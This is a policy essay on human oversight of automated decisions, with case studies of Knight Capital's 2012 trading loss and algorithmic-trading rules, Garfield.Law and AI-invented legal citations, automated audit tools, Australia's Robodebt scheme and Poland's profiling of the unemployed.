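Knight's own reviews hadn't found the gap. Before the rule took effect, its compliance department listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 another Knight desk mistakenly traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. In March 2012 the chief executive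 signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The certificate should have said that the controls themselves complied, but he didn't notice the difference.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. This first outside review in the case came more than a year after the loss.

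### An exam for the people who build the algorithms

American brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that licenses their staff. People who traded shares had long needed to pass an exam and register, but those who only designed trading software did not, as the SEC noted when FINRA proposed to change this.

Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016), some people who work on algorithmic trading strategies in shares or convertible debt have had to pass the Series 57 exam and register as Securities Traders since 30 January 2017. The requirement covers anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a strategy, and anyone who supervises or directs that work from day to day. FINRA introduced it by amending NASD Rule 1032(f), and FINRA's registration categories are now in Rule 1220.

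FINRA wants each firm to have at least one registered person who understands both the strategy and the code. If a head trader designs a strategy and a lead developer runs the team that programs it, both must register, but junior developers normally don't have to. A firm that buys a finished algorithm still needs a registered person to monitor it. The registration rule covers routers that split up orders, as Knight's did, but not those that only pass on whole orders. It also covers changes to an algorithm's logic, such as a new benchmark index, but generally not a change of data supplier.

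The exam mainly addresses FINRA's worry that developers might not know the securities rules well enough. FINRA describes the aim as "a basic level of familiarity" with the firm's regulatory obligations. Ordinary share traders take the same exam, so passing it doesn't show that someone can test software, install it safely on several servers or shut it down in an emergency.

### What the EU requires of trading firms

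The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), numbered 2017/589 and usually called RTS 6, sets the detailed rules under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. A firm must employ enough people who understand its algorithms, how to test and monitor them, its trading strategies and its legal obligations. The firm itself defines the necessary skills and trains and evaluates its staff, and EU law doesn't require an exam. Compliance staff need only a general understanding of the algorithms, but they and the risk staff must have enough authority to challenge traders.

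Before using an algorithm, the firm must test it separately from its live systems, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. Once the algorithm is trading, automatic controls must:

- block orders with prices outside set limits, or with an unusually large value or number of shares;
- cap the number of messages sent to an exchange;
- disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on;
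- block orders that could breach the firm's own risk limits.

People must also monitor the trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, reads the regulation as requiring monitoring by both the trader in charge and someone independent of that trader. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that the head of the trading desk isn't independent enough and that an IT department lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader. The independent monitor can still be an employee of the firm.

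In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, on every exchange. The regulation calls this "kill functionality".

Every year the risk management department must review the algorithms and controls and write a validation report. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior managers approve it. The review must include a test of whether the firm's systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Everyone involved may work for the firm, as with the validation of credit models at banks. Internal reviewers can confirm that the existing controls work but fail to notice that one is missing, as happened at Knight.

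### Which controls would have stopped Knight

The EU rules came later and never applied to Knight's American business, but they can be compared with each stage of the failure. The dollar figure is based on the assumption that positions grew at a steady pace.

| Stage of the failure | EU control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2005: Knight moves Power Peg's counter | Testing after a substantial update | Reveals the fault, but only if someone tests code that is no longer in use |
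| From 27 July 2012: a technician misses a server | Review of each important change before it goes live | Uncertain, because a reviewer could approve the code without checking every server |
| 8:01: the warning emails begin | Real-time monitoring | Uncertain, because the required alerts concern unexpected trading, which hadn't started |
| 9:30: the router repeats orders | Execution limit, message cap and risk limits | Stop the router automatically, perhaps within seconds |
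| After 9:30: unwanted positions grow | Alert within five seconds | Warns staff when positions are around $12 million |
| Staff remove the new code | Shutdown plan | Staff switch the router off before trying to repair it |

The automatic limits are the most convincing part of the EU rules because they work even if nobody knows that Power Peg exists. The earlier controls depend on someone thinking to check for a specific problem, such as old code that is still on a server.

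The kill function would have been of limited help to Knight, because it cancels orders that are still waiting, and Knight's losses came from trades that had already gone through. Power Peg would also have kept sending new orders until somebody shut down the router, which is why the regulation separately requires plans for shutting down an algorithm.

Limits on the size of each order might not have helped either, because child orders are small. In its briefing, ESMA expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the customer's original order, to prevent "possible loops of the executing algorithm". The SEC pointed out in 2013 that Knight lacked a control comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Such a check would have stopped Power Peg as soon as it filled each customer's order. But the briefing isn't binding, and it came out more than 13 years after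 Knight's loss.

### How tight the limits should be

Firms mostly choose their own limits, and a tight limit sometimes stops legitimate trading. Suppose a firm's limits wrongly halt its trading once a month, costing $50,000 each time, or $600,000 a year. The limits would pay for themselves if they prevented one loss the size of Knight's about every 770 years. On these invented figures, a firm should accept many false alarms.

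The market as a whole may not benefit from every halt, though. Trading firms supply many of the offers to buy and sell that other investors rely on. If prices fall sharply and several firms' limits halt their trading at once, fewer buyers remain and prices may fall further. The EU regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder, but each firm can plan only for its own shutdown.

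Traders also have an interest in loose limits, because blocking an order may lose them a profit. ESMA distinguishes "soft blocks", which warn a trader who may then proceed, from "hard blocks", which traders must not be able to override on their own or avoid by splitting up an order. Any change to a hard block should involve the risk and compliance departments.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

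Britain still applies RTS 6, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money complied with it. According to the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), all ten had adequate controls for checking orders before the orders reached the market. Many had placed these controls on an internal server, so an order that breached them couldn't leave the firm.

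The weaknesses were mostly in the human part of the system. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge traders effectively. Some firms had no formal written procedures for installing algorithms, and it was often unclear who was responsible for key steps. These problems closely resemble what went wrong at Knight. Some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' tests.

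The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes a review of ten firms. The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and used attestations, formal statements meant to ensure progress, with two of them. The findings on pre-trade limits are encouraging, but ten firms are a small sample. The FCA worked from the firms' documents, data and meetings, and did not report testing their systems with faulty orders.

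In 2024, ESMA and national supervisors examined the same controls across the EU, after a flash crash (a sudden and very steep fall in prices) hit Nordic markets in 2022. They found that most firms had the controls but applied and managed them in different ways that were "not always robust".

### When the algorithm uses AI

Trading isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so supervisors have to rely on existing trading rules. ESMA's briefing notes that AI models can change gradually. If each weekly update made a model trade 1% more heavily, it would be trading about 68% more heavily after a year, although no single update seemed large enough to require new tests. ESMA expects firms to watch for this build-up and suggests that they consider new tests after retraining a model.

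Some firms use AI to generate trading signals, which a conventional algorithm then turns into orders, often with no human intervention. ESMA wants firms to consider these signals when they set their limits. Automatic limits suit AI well because they can stop an order that is too large even when nobody can explain the model behind it. They are much less useful against a model that learns to manipulate prices with many small orders, each within the limits. To detect such manipulation, firms depend on the separate surveillance systems that RTS 6 requires, and the FCA found that some firms hadn't invested enough in theirs.

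The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, said in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026) that firms must be able to explain and audit their algorithms. It also said it would request validation reports from some firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026.

ESMA says that trading is algorithmic if a computer determines the price, timing or size of orders, even if a trader authorises each one, so firms can't avoid these rules by adding a person to approve them.

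### Does it help to license individuals?

Knight's failure was largely organisational. The firm had no second check on installations, no working limit on its total exposure and no plan for an emergency. Requiring staff to pass an exam on securities rules wouldn't have fixed any of these problems. The registration requirement might not have covered the technician who missed the server, because FINRA exempts staff who only integrate an algorithm into a firm's systems or test its connections.

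FINRA argues that registration makes a firm identify who is responsible for each algorithm and that competent supervisors will influence the people who work for them. It doesn't present the registration exam as a substitute for controls. It also tells firms to track changes to their code, review test results and require approvals, and the firm remains responsible for whatever its algorithms do.

A licensed developer answerable for Knight's router might have insisted on deleting Power Peg years earlier. But that developer would also have needed time to do the work and the authority to delay a launch, and a licence provides neither. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have protected Knight even if every developer had been careless, so it deserves priority over licensing.

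FINRA issued its notice before the requirement took effect, so it can't show whether failures became rarer. Supervisors could look for an effect by comparing erroneous orders in shares with those in government bonds, which the requirement doesn't cover, before and after January 2017.

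## An AI law firm and automated tools in company audits

In law and accounting, which the European Parliament named alongside medicine in its 2020 resolution, a qualified person is accountable for the finished work. In England and Wales, a solicitor is accountable for the claims that an AI-based law firm prepares. An auditor signs the opinion on a company's accounts, even if software examined most of the transactions.

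The public interests at stake are the proper administration of justice and reliable company accounts. The Proportionality Test Directive, which no longer binds the United Kingdom, lists only the first, so a member state would probably have to justify audit rules as a way to fight fraud. The administration of justice also depends on people being able to afford to bring a claim, so strict oversight can harm it by making legal services too expensive.

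### How Garfield pursues a debt

Garfield.Law helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, founded it with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, called it the first purely AI-based law firm it had authorised. The firm has been licensed since 14 March 2025, according to the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*.

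Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how the firm, Garfield, pursues unpaid debts. A client uploads an unpaid invoice and any written contract. Garfield checks whether the deadline for suing has passed and, if the debtor is a company, whether it is solvent. It then offers to write a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor still doesn't pay, Garfield drafts a claim and sends it to the court. It applies for default judgment in the creditor's favour if the debtor ignores the claim, and prepares the case for trial if the debtor disputes it.

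Language models read and draft the documents, but conventional code applies fixed rules such as the £10,000 limit and the deadline for suing. Long said in the American Arbitration Association's August 2025 interview *Garfield Law* that the firm spends most of its development time on testing, which includes having the software play a client with a debt to collect.

The SRA doesn't let Garfield propose case law, because language models sometimes invent court decisions, and it requires the client to approve each step before Garfield takes it.

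The client's approval is a good check on facts. If the software has mistaken the debtor's company number for the client's, the client is the person most likely to notice. But a client such as a plumber can't tell whether Garfield has calculated a legal deadline correctly, so this approval doesn't replace oversight by a qualified professional.

### The solicitor who answers for it

Under the SRA's rules, named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. The register lists Young as head of both legal practice and finance, and he is also the firm's compliance officer. He is qualified, and he could lose his right to practise for serious misconduct. But he is the founder and chief executive, so he has a commercial interest in handling more claims with less checking.

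Independent oversight therefore has to come from the SRA, which examined the firm for eight months before authorising it. Young said in the interview that he had quarterly meetings with the regulator. He also recalled being told that a system as good as a reasonably competent human was "more than good enough". The standard is sensible, but someone has to measure whether Garfield meets it.

The Law Gazette reported that Young was personally checking every output when the firm launched, but that this would not be viable if the business grew quickly. He told Legal Futures that he would move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results, much as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals. He didn't say what error rate would justify the change. In August 2025, the American Arbitration Association's interviewers still described him as reviewing all outputs, and it is unclear whether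 he has since moved to sampling.

Garfield must also carry the minimum insurance that the SRA requires of every law firm. That insurance could compensate a client who loses a valid claim because Garfield missed a deadline. It gives much less protection to someone whom Garfield wrongly pursues, because that person isn't the firm's client and normally can't sue the other side's lawyers for negligence.

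### What supervision by a lawyer means

Conducting litigation is a reserved activity in England and Wales, but law firms have long relied on unqualified staff to do much of the work. A dispute over unpaid legal fees put this practice in doubt. According to Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, Charles Russell Speechlys hired another firm, Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors, to pursue two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, for the fees. Goldsmith Bowers' head of commercial litigation issued the proceedings but wasn't authorised to conduct litigation.

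In September 2025, as Clyde & Co explains, the High Court held that unauthorised staff could assist a solicitor but could not conduct litigation themselves, even under supervision.

The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), a professional body whose members include many of the people affected, appealed and won. The Court of Appeal gave its judgment, *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026), on 31 March. *Mazur decision* (Crowther, Williams and Brain, 2026) quotes the central ruling that an unauthorised person may carry out any litigation task on behalf of an authorised person, such as a solicitor, who remains responsible for it. In law, the solicitor is then the person conducting the litigation. The ruling is final because nobody is appealing further, according to *Mazur* (Coupland, 2026).

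To keep responsibility for work, solicitors must exercise proper direction, management, supervision and control, according to guidance from the SRA. As an example of ineffective supervision, the guidance describes a solicitor with their own caseload who supervises ten paralegals but reviews their work only every few months, Legal Futures reported. In some cases the solicitor might need to be aware of every file, according to Taddia (2026), in *SRA Tells Firms To Match Oversight To Risk After Mazur*.

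The judges were considering people, not software, but by analogy Young conducts Garfield's litigation and may check a sample of its documents if he really controls the work. The guidance likewise allows firms to use AI to help with supervision, provided an authorised person remains accountable.

Garfield currently seems small enough to check every document instead of a sample. The firm said in 2026 that clients had started more than 600 claims in just over a year, or about 12 a week. If each claim produced five documents and a solicitor spent six minutes on each, checking them all would take about six hours a week. With ten times as many claims, it would take about 60 hours, and Garfield would have to hire another solicitor or check less.

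### Invented citations and the duty to verify

*Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice from the SRA to solicitors, summarises *Ayinde*, a 2025 High Court judgment on lawyers' use of AI. The judgment covered two cases in which lawyers had put false citations before a court. In the case the judgment is named after, a solicitor and a barrister faced an application to make them pay the legal costs they had wasted, and the court referred both to their regulators. The court held that lawyers are personally responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, whatever tools they used to draft it.

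The SRA's notice adds that AI has no legal personality, so no one else can take over the lawyer's responsibility. A supervising solicitor may also be in breach if a junior colleague's invented citations reach the court without adequate review.

The problem has continued since *Ayinde*. Between July 2025 and July 2026 the SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). Nobody knows how many documents lawyers prepared with AI in that time, so the figure doesn't measure how common such mistakes are. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a London court criticised Pinsent Masons, a large commercial firm, over false submissions based on AI, so the mistakes aren't limited to small or badly run practices.

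Checking that a case exists takes a few minutes and no special talent. Lawyers who file invented cases have the knowledge and authority to prevent the mistake, but they haven't checked. Personal sanctions suit this kind of failure because they give lawyers a strong reason to check. Opponents and judges can also check citations, so a lawyer who doesn't runs a real risk of being caught.

Garfield's ban on proposing case law works even when the reviewer is tired, like the automatic trading limits that Knight Capital lacked. But the ban also means that a relevant case could be missed. Solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases they know of that are likely to affect the outcome. A solicitor who reads the file might recognise that an earlier decision matters, but if Garfield checks only a sample, there may be no one to recognise it.

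### The first trial

On 14 May 2026 Garfield won its first trial, for Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant whose client owed her £7,000. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that she used the software for all the legal work before the trial, including four witness statements and the response to a counterclaim. After a three-hour hearing the judge awarded her the full amount and dismissed the counterclaim.

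Legal Cheek wrote that no lawyer had handled the pre-trial work. That claim is hard to reconcile with Young's role as the responsible solicitor if he was still checking every document. He also asked a barristers' chambers for the names of junior barristers when Taquidir decided not to represent herself. Dominic Li, the barrister she chose, said the case turned on an oral agreement and that advocacy at trial "remained essential".

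Taquidir paid Garfield about £400, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*. It is unclear from the reports whether this included Li's fee, so the case may have cost Taquidir more.

Garfield says it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000, or about £830 per claim started. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many claims failed, how many documents contained mistakes, or how many debtors would have paid after an ordinary letter from the creditor. On Garfield AI's podcast, *Litigating AI*, Young describes a client who recovered about £7,000 after four minutes' work and one letter before action. A template from the internet might have done the same, although a letter from a law firm is probably more persuasive.

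### What a solicitor's review would cost

The best argument against requiring a professional to review everything is that many people would then get no help at all. If a solicitor's time costs £200 an hour, the £7.50 that Garfield charges for a letter before action would pay for two minutes and 15 seconds of it, and the £2 reminder for 36 seconds. Ten minutes of a solicitor's time on each letter would alone cost about £33.

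Clients can't easily pass this cost on to the debtor. The loser of an English court case generally pays the winner's legal costs, but in small claims the winner can recover only small fixed amounts. It would therefore be foolish to spend £600 on a solicitor to recover £800, even with a strong case. Young says Taquidir couldn't afford lawyers and that her case wouldn't have existed without Garfield.

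Requiring more review might also push people towards general chatbots, which offer neither a responsible solicitor nor insurance. In a speech on AI and civil justice, Briggs (2026) expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims by people without lawyers. If these people would use AI anyway, a regulated service with light checks may be safer than an unregulated chatbot with no checks.

It's much harder to say how many people need this help. Young told the American Arbitration Association that between £6 billion and more than £23 billion of small debts in England go uncollected each year, depending on the survey. On his podcast, the upper figure was £30 billion to £50 billion, including invoices that customers pay late. Even the lowest figure doesn't show how much creditors could recover with cheaper legal help, since some debtors are insolvent and some have good reasons not to pay.

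Many of Garfield's clients didn't lack legal help, either. Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*, from the firm's first months, reported that about two fifths of users were lawyers, and that most of the law firms were collecting their own debts. The rest ranged from sole traders to very large companies, and included doctors pursuing patients whose insurance hadn't covered the full bill. When a doctor pursues a patient, the person who can't afford a lawyer may well be the patient. Young argues that defendants also benefit because they receive properly presented claims, but a clear claim is still a problem for a defendant who doesn't owe the money.

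### When lighter review is enough

Lighter review makes sense when a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. The break-even calculation near the beginning left out the cost of reviewers' time, but with claims this small, that cost often determines whether review is worthwhile.

Suppose 2% of Garfield's reminder letters contain a mistake, and each mistake costs somebody £50 to sort out. The average loss is £1 a letter. A six-minute check by a solicitor costs £20, so checking every letter would cost £20 for each £1 saved, even if the solicitor caught every mistake. Checking one letter in 20 would cost an average of £1 a letter, and could still reveal a fault that affects many letters.

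Now suppose 2% of applications for default judgment are wrong, and each wrong one does £3,000 of harm. The average loss is £60 per application, so a reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes saves £36 for the same £20. The error rates and sums are invented, but a mistaken judgment really can be harder to correct than a mistaken reminder, which the debtor can simply reply to. If the claim form never arrived, perhaps because it went to an old address, the debtor may discover the judgment only when a bank refuses a loan. The court can set the judgment aside, but the debtor has to apply and may be charged a fee.

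Garfield's client pays for the review, but much of the benefit goes to the debtor. Clients so have little reason to choose a more expensive firm that checks applications for default judgment carefully, and a firm that wants to keep its prices low has little reason to offer such checks. A regulator could correct this by requiring a solicitor to check every application for default judgment, while allowing firms to check only a sample of reminders. It could also require a solicitor to check every case where the legal deadline for claiming the debt is close, because a creditor who misses it may lose the claim permanently.

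The amount of money at stake is a poor guide to how much review a service needs. According to Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, the SRA authorised a second AI-based firm in February 2026, LawFairy, which analyses visa eligibility and routes to citizenship. A client who relies on a wrong answer might miss the chance to stay in the country, and no insurance payment would fully compensate for that. Experience with small debts is therefore weak evidence for how closely lawyers should check immigration advice.

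Some firms expect to drop the checks. Crosby uses AI to negotiate and review business contracts, and its lawyers review every output. But its chief executive wrote that this review "won't be necessary in the future", according to the Law Gazette's *Do solicitors need a new type of insurance to protect themselves*. The company wants to buy liability insurance for its AI agents. An insurer that had to pay for mistakes would have a reason to measure them, but only the ones that clients notice and claim for.

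### Automated tools in company audits

Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a true and fair view of its finances. They used to examine a small sample of transactions, but software can now go through a whole year's ledger and pick out unusual entries, such as a large sale recorded late at night just before the year ended. Auditors then investigate these entries.

Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, when a firm audits a company, the senior statutory auditor signs the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. Auditors must be qualified, and they can't be employees or directors of the company they audit. These rules come close to the independent, qualified oversight that Parliament intended, although the company still pays the auditor's fee.

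The signing auditor stays responsible because the law requires that person's opinion, not the software's. They can decide that an unusual entry has an innocent explanation, or refuse to approve the accounts until the directors produce evidence. An auditor who knowingly or recklessly signs a materially misleading report commits a crime. As in *Ayinde*, a professional who could blame the tool would have much less reason to question its results.

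But a signature doesn't show whether the tools improve the audit. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, published a review of how the six largest audit firms certify automated tools before their staff use them. The firms had processes for approving the tools but didn't formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. At the same time, the regulator published guidance that works through a hypothetical AI tool and explains what auditors should document.

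Audits that use the same certified tool can easily differ in quality. Suppose a ledger has a million entries, of which 50 are fraudulent, and the tool flags 2,000 entries, including 40 of the fraudulent ones. An audit team that investigates every flag and recognises 60% of the frauds it sees will find 24. A team that has time for only 200 randomly chosen flags will see about four frauds and recognise two or three. The tool worked as its developers intended in both audits. Even the rushed team does far better than it would by picking 200 entries from the whole ledger, but neither team will find the ten frauds that the tool missed if it assumes that unflagged entries are safe.

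A firm could measure the effect by planting false entries in a copy of a ledger, or by rerunning a tool on old audits where a serious mistake was found later. Comparing audits that used the tool with audits that didn't would be misleading, because firms may use their best software on their largest and most complicated clients.

The access argument also applies to audits, and the law already addresses it in part by exempting most small companies from them. For larger companies, the case for lighter review is much weaker than for small debts, because wrong accounts also harm lenders and investors. In a legal dispute, the opponent has every reason to check for invented citations, but a company has no such reason to look for mistakes that make its accounts look better, so these mistakes can stay hidden for years.

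## Welfare debts and benefits decided by algorithm

When a state automates welfare decisions, it runs the software, employs the people who check it and can change the law that applies to both. Claimants can't go to another government for their benefits. They therefore depend heavily on overseers that the responsible department doesn't control.

The Proportionality Test Directive lists both sound social security finances and social policy objectives as public interests, and the two conflict here. Overpayments cost taxpayers money, but a false debt or a refusal of help harms people who have little to fall back on. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software often raised debts that no official had examined. In Poland, job centre advisers could overrule the software that sorted the unemployed, but seldom did.

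### How averaging invented income

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid out benefits, began a debt recovery scheme popularly known as Robodebt. The department wanted to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator.

The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The software spread the total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

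Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, or A$1,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$500 each, so she seems to have hidden A$500 every time she reported. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$175 a fortnight, or a debt of A$2,275 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

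The size and direction of the error depend on when people work. The table applies the same invented benefit rules to four people who each earn A$13,000 and report it correctly.

| Earnings and benefit claims | Correct benefit for the year | Benefit according to averaging | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, claims only in the other 13 | A$7,800 | A$5,525 | A$2,275 |
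| A$2,600 in each of 5 fortnights, claims all year | A$12,600 | A$11,050 | A$1,550 |
| A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, claims all year | A$10,075 | A$11,050 | None |
| A$500 in every fortnight, claims all year | A$11,050 | A$11,050 | None |

Averaging gives the right answer only for the last person, whose earnings never change. (The third person appears to have received A$975 too little.) The department was using the method on the people for whom it worked worst. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings. Students are affected especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

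A scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside the EU's AI Act, because a spreadsheet could do its calculation without artificial intelligence.

### Claimants had to disprove the debt

A mismatch with tax records is a good reason to look into a case. Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated these mismatches and could ask an employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the claimant was asked to explain the mismatch instead. If the claimant didn't reply or couldn't supply the details, the system could use their average income to raise a debt without an officer examining the file.

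Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how people then had to disprove the debt, often with bank statements and payslips from several years earlier. The department had the power to request those documents or compel others to produce them, so it left the search to people who were less able to do it. A former waiter whose restaurant has closed, for example, may be unable to get a payslip from 2011.

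This saved the department the cost of checking, but a debt could stand because someone had moved house and never got the letter, or found it easier to pay than to dispute it.

### The lawyers' advice

Government lawyers were the first to spot the legal problem. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that their department raised the need for new legislation with the Department of Human Services throughout January and February 2015. On 20 February, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this possible need, and agreed that officials should develop the proposal. The inquiry later found that the version that reached the cabinet was misleading.

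These lawyers were qualified and their advice was right, but legal advice belongs to the client, and in-house lawyers can't publish it or stop a scheme that goes ahead despite it. In 2018 a private law firm, Clayton Utz, also concluded in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but the Department of Social Services never had the firm finalise it. The firm's independence made little difference while the department controlled what happened to the advice. A rule that automatically sent such advice to the government's chief legal adviser might have forced an earlier decision.

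### The Ombudsman and the tribunal

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, is independent of the departments but can only recommend changes. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised the scheme's letters and the poor help available to claimants, but didn't settle whether averaging was lawful. The inquiry later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. The report did some harm, because the scheme's defenders could cite an independent review that had not recommended stopping it.

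The Administrative Appeals Tribunal got much further, identifying the central fault within a year of the scheme's move online. Its members, many of them lawyers, could decide individual cases afresh. In March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that average income couldn't prove a debt. Other rulings reached the same conclusion. Of the overseers, the tribunal was probably the closest to the "independent oversight by qualified professionals" that the European Parliament later described.

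If the department thought Carney was wrong, it could have appealed and obtained a more authoritative public ruling. It did not appeal or apply his reasoning to other claimants, and the tribunal generally did not publish decisions at this level, so most people with similar debts never heard of Carney's decisions.

Outside review helped only the people who asked for it, as with health insurers' refusals. The law could protect the others by requiring a department that loses such a case either to appeal within a fixed time or to change its practice for everybody.

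### The Federal Court

A court could settle the legal question in public only if it had a case to decide. Madeleine Masterton, a former student, challenged her debt in 2019, but the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court nothing to decide. Deanna Amato continued her challenge even after the government had dropped her debt. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no lawful basis, and the court made a declaration to that effect.

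That month the government also announced that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging. According to APRA, the scheme had faced heavy public criticism since the end of 2016, about three years earlier. Suing was not worth the money for most claimants, since a lawyer could easily cost more than the debt. Masterton and Amato had the support of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service. Without a body willing to pay for test cases, the court might never have ruled.

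### What the Royal Commission uncovered

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. It found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Unlike the Ombudsman, the commission established what officials had known. It could compel evidence, and it sat in public, where giving a misleading answer was riskier. The government produced over 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses testified, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). But the commission began almost three years after the government had stopped using averaging, too late to prevent any of the failure.

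The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. It had claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court when it approved a first class action settlement in 2021. The New Daily values that settlement at A$1.2 billion, and iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* values it at A$1.8 billion. The difference probably comes from how each counted debts that the government refunded or cancelled. Only about A$112 million of the settlement was compensation.

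A group of claimants appealed after new evidence emerged, arguing that this settlement had been unfair. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. This includes A$475 million for compensation (Services Australia, *Notice of proposed settlement*, 2025), A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the settlement (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. Fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

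The scheme also failed to protect public funds. The two settlements and the Royal Commission's budget of about A$30 million total roughly A$690 million, on top of the refunds and the cost of running the scheme. Checking payslips first would have served both public interests, so they conflicted much less than the scheme's designers assumed.

### Australian reform since the inquiry

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services. It wanted agencies to tell people when they use automation, give them a clear way to seek review, and publish the rules behind the software in a form that independent experts can examine. It also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit these systems.

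According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice*, the Attorney-General claimed in 2025 that there had been "significant progress" on the recommendations. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024 and has a panel for cases that raise wider questions about how officials make decisions. The panel could help turn a ruling for one claimant into a rule for others. Work on the legal framework was slower, and the government was still consulting on it in late 2024.

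From 10 December 2026, an amendment to Australia's privacy law will require organisations, including federal agencies, to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs. Under such a rule, claimants could have learned that software was involved in their debts, but not necessarily that it worked by averaging, which they needed to know to challenge the debts.

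### How Poland sorted the unemployed

Poland had too few places in programmes such as training and subsidised work for all its unemployed people. In 2011, fewer than 13% of those registered as unemployed took part. The law gave priority to certain groups, but these groups included about 90% of the unemployed, so job centre staff largely decided who got a place.

From 2014 the labour ministry tried to control those choices with software that sorted people into three profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that people in profile I were likely to find work soon and needed little help. Job centres spent most of their resources on profile II. Profile III was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, who in practice got very little help. HIIG reports that 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

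The software scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and education, came from registration records, and an adviser entered the other 16 during an interview by choosing from a fixed list. If a jobseeker had three reasons for registering, the adviser could enter only one. Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points, and a formula turned the points into a profile. The ministry instructed advisers to conceal the questionnaire from jobseekers, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

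The adviser then accepted the profile or changed it. According to early figures cited by AlgorithmWatch, advisers changed just under 1% of profiles. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study how staff oversaw the software. They put the rate below 4%.

Advisers formally made the decision, but many offices made it hard for them to depart from the computer's profile. Besides the heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from managers that the EDPS described, advisers feared trouble if someone later questioned a decision. They also had to justify a profile only if it differed from the computer's, so agreeing was always less work.

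### What a low override rate can hide

Many advisers were probably rubber-stamping the results, but a low override rate can also mean that the software is usually right, as the earlier example of careful and careless reviewers showed. In Poland there was another explanation. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff were critical of the algorithm and sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it.

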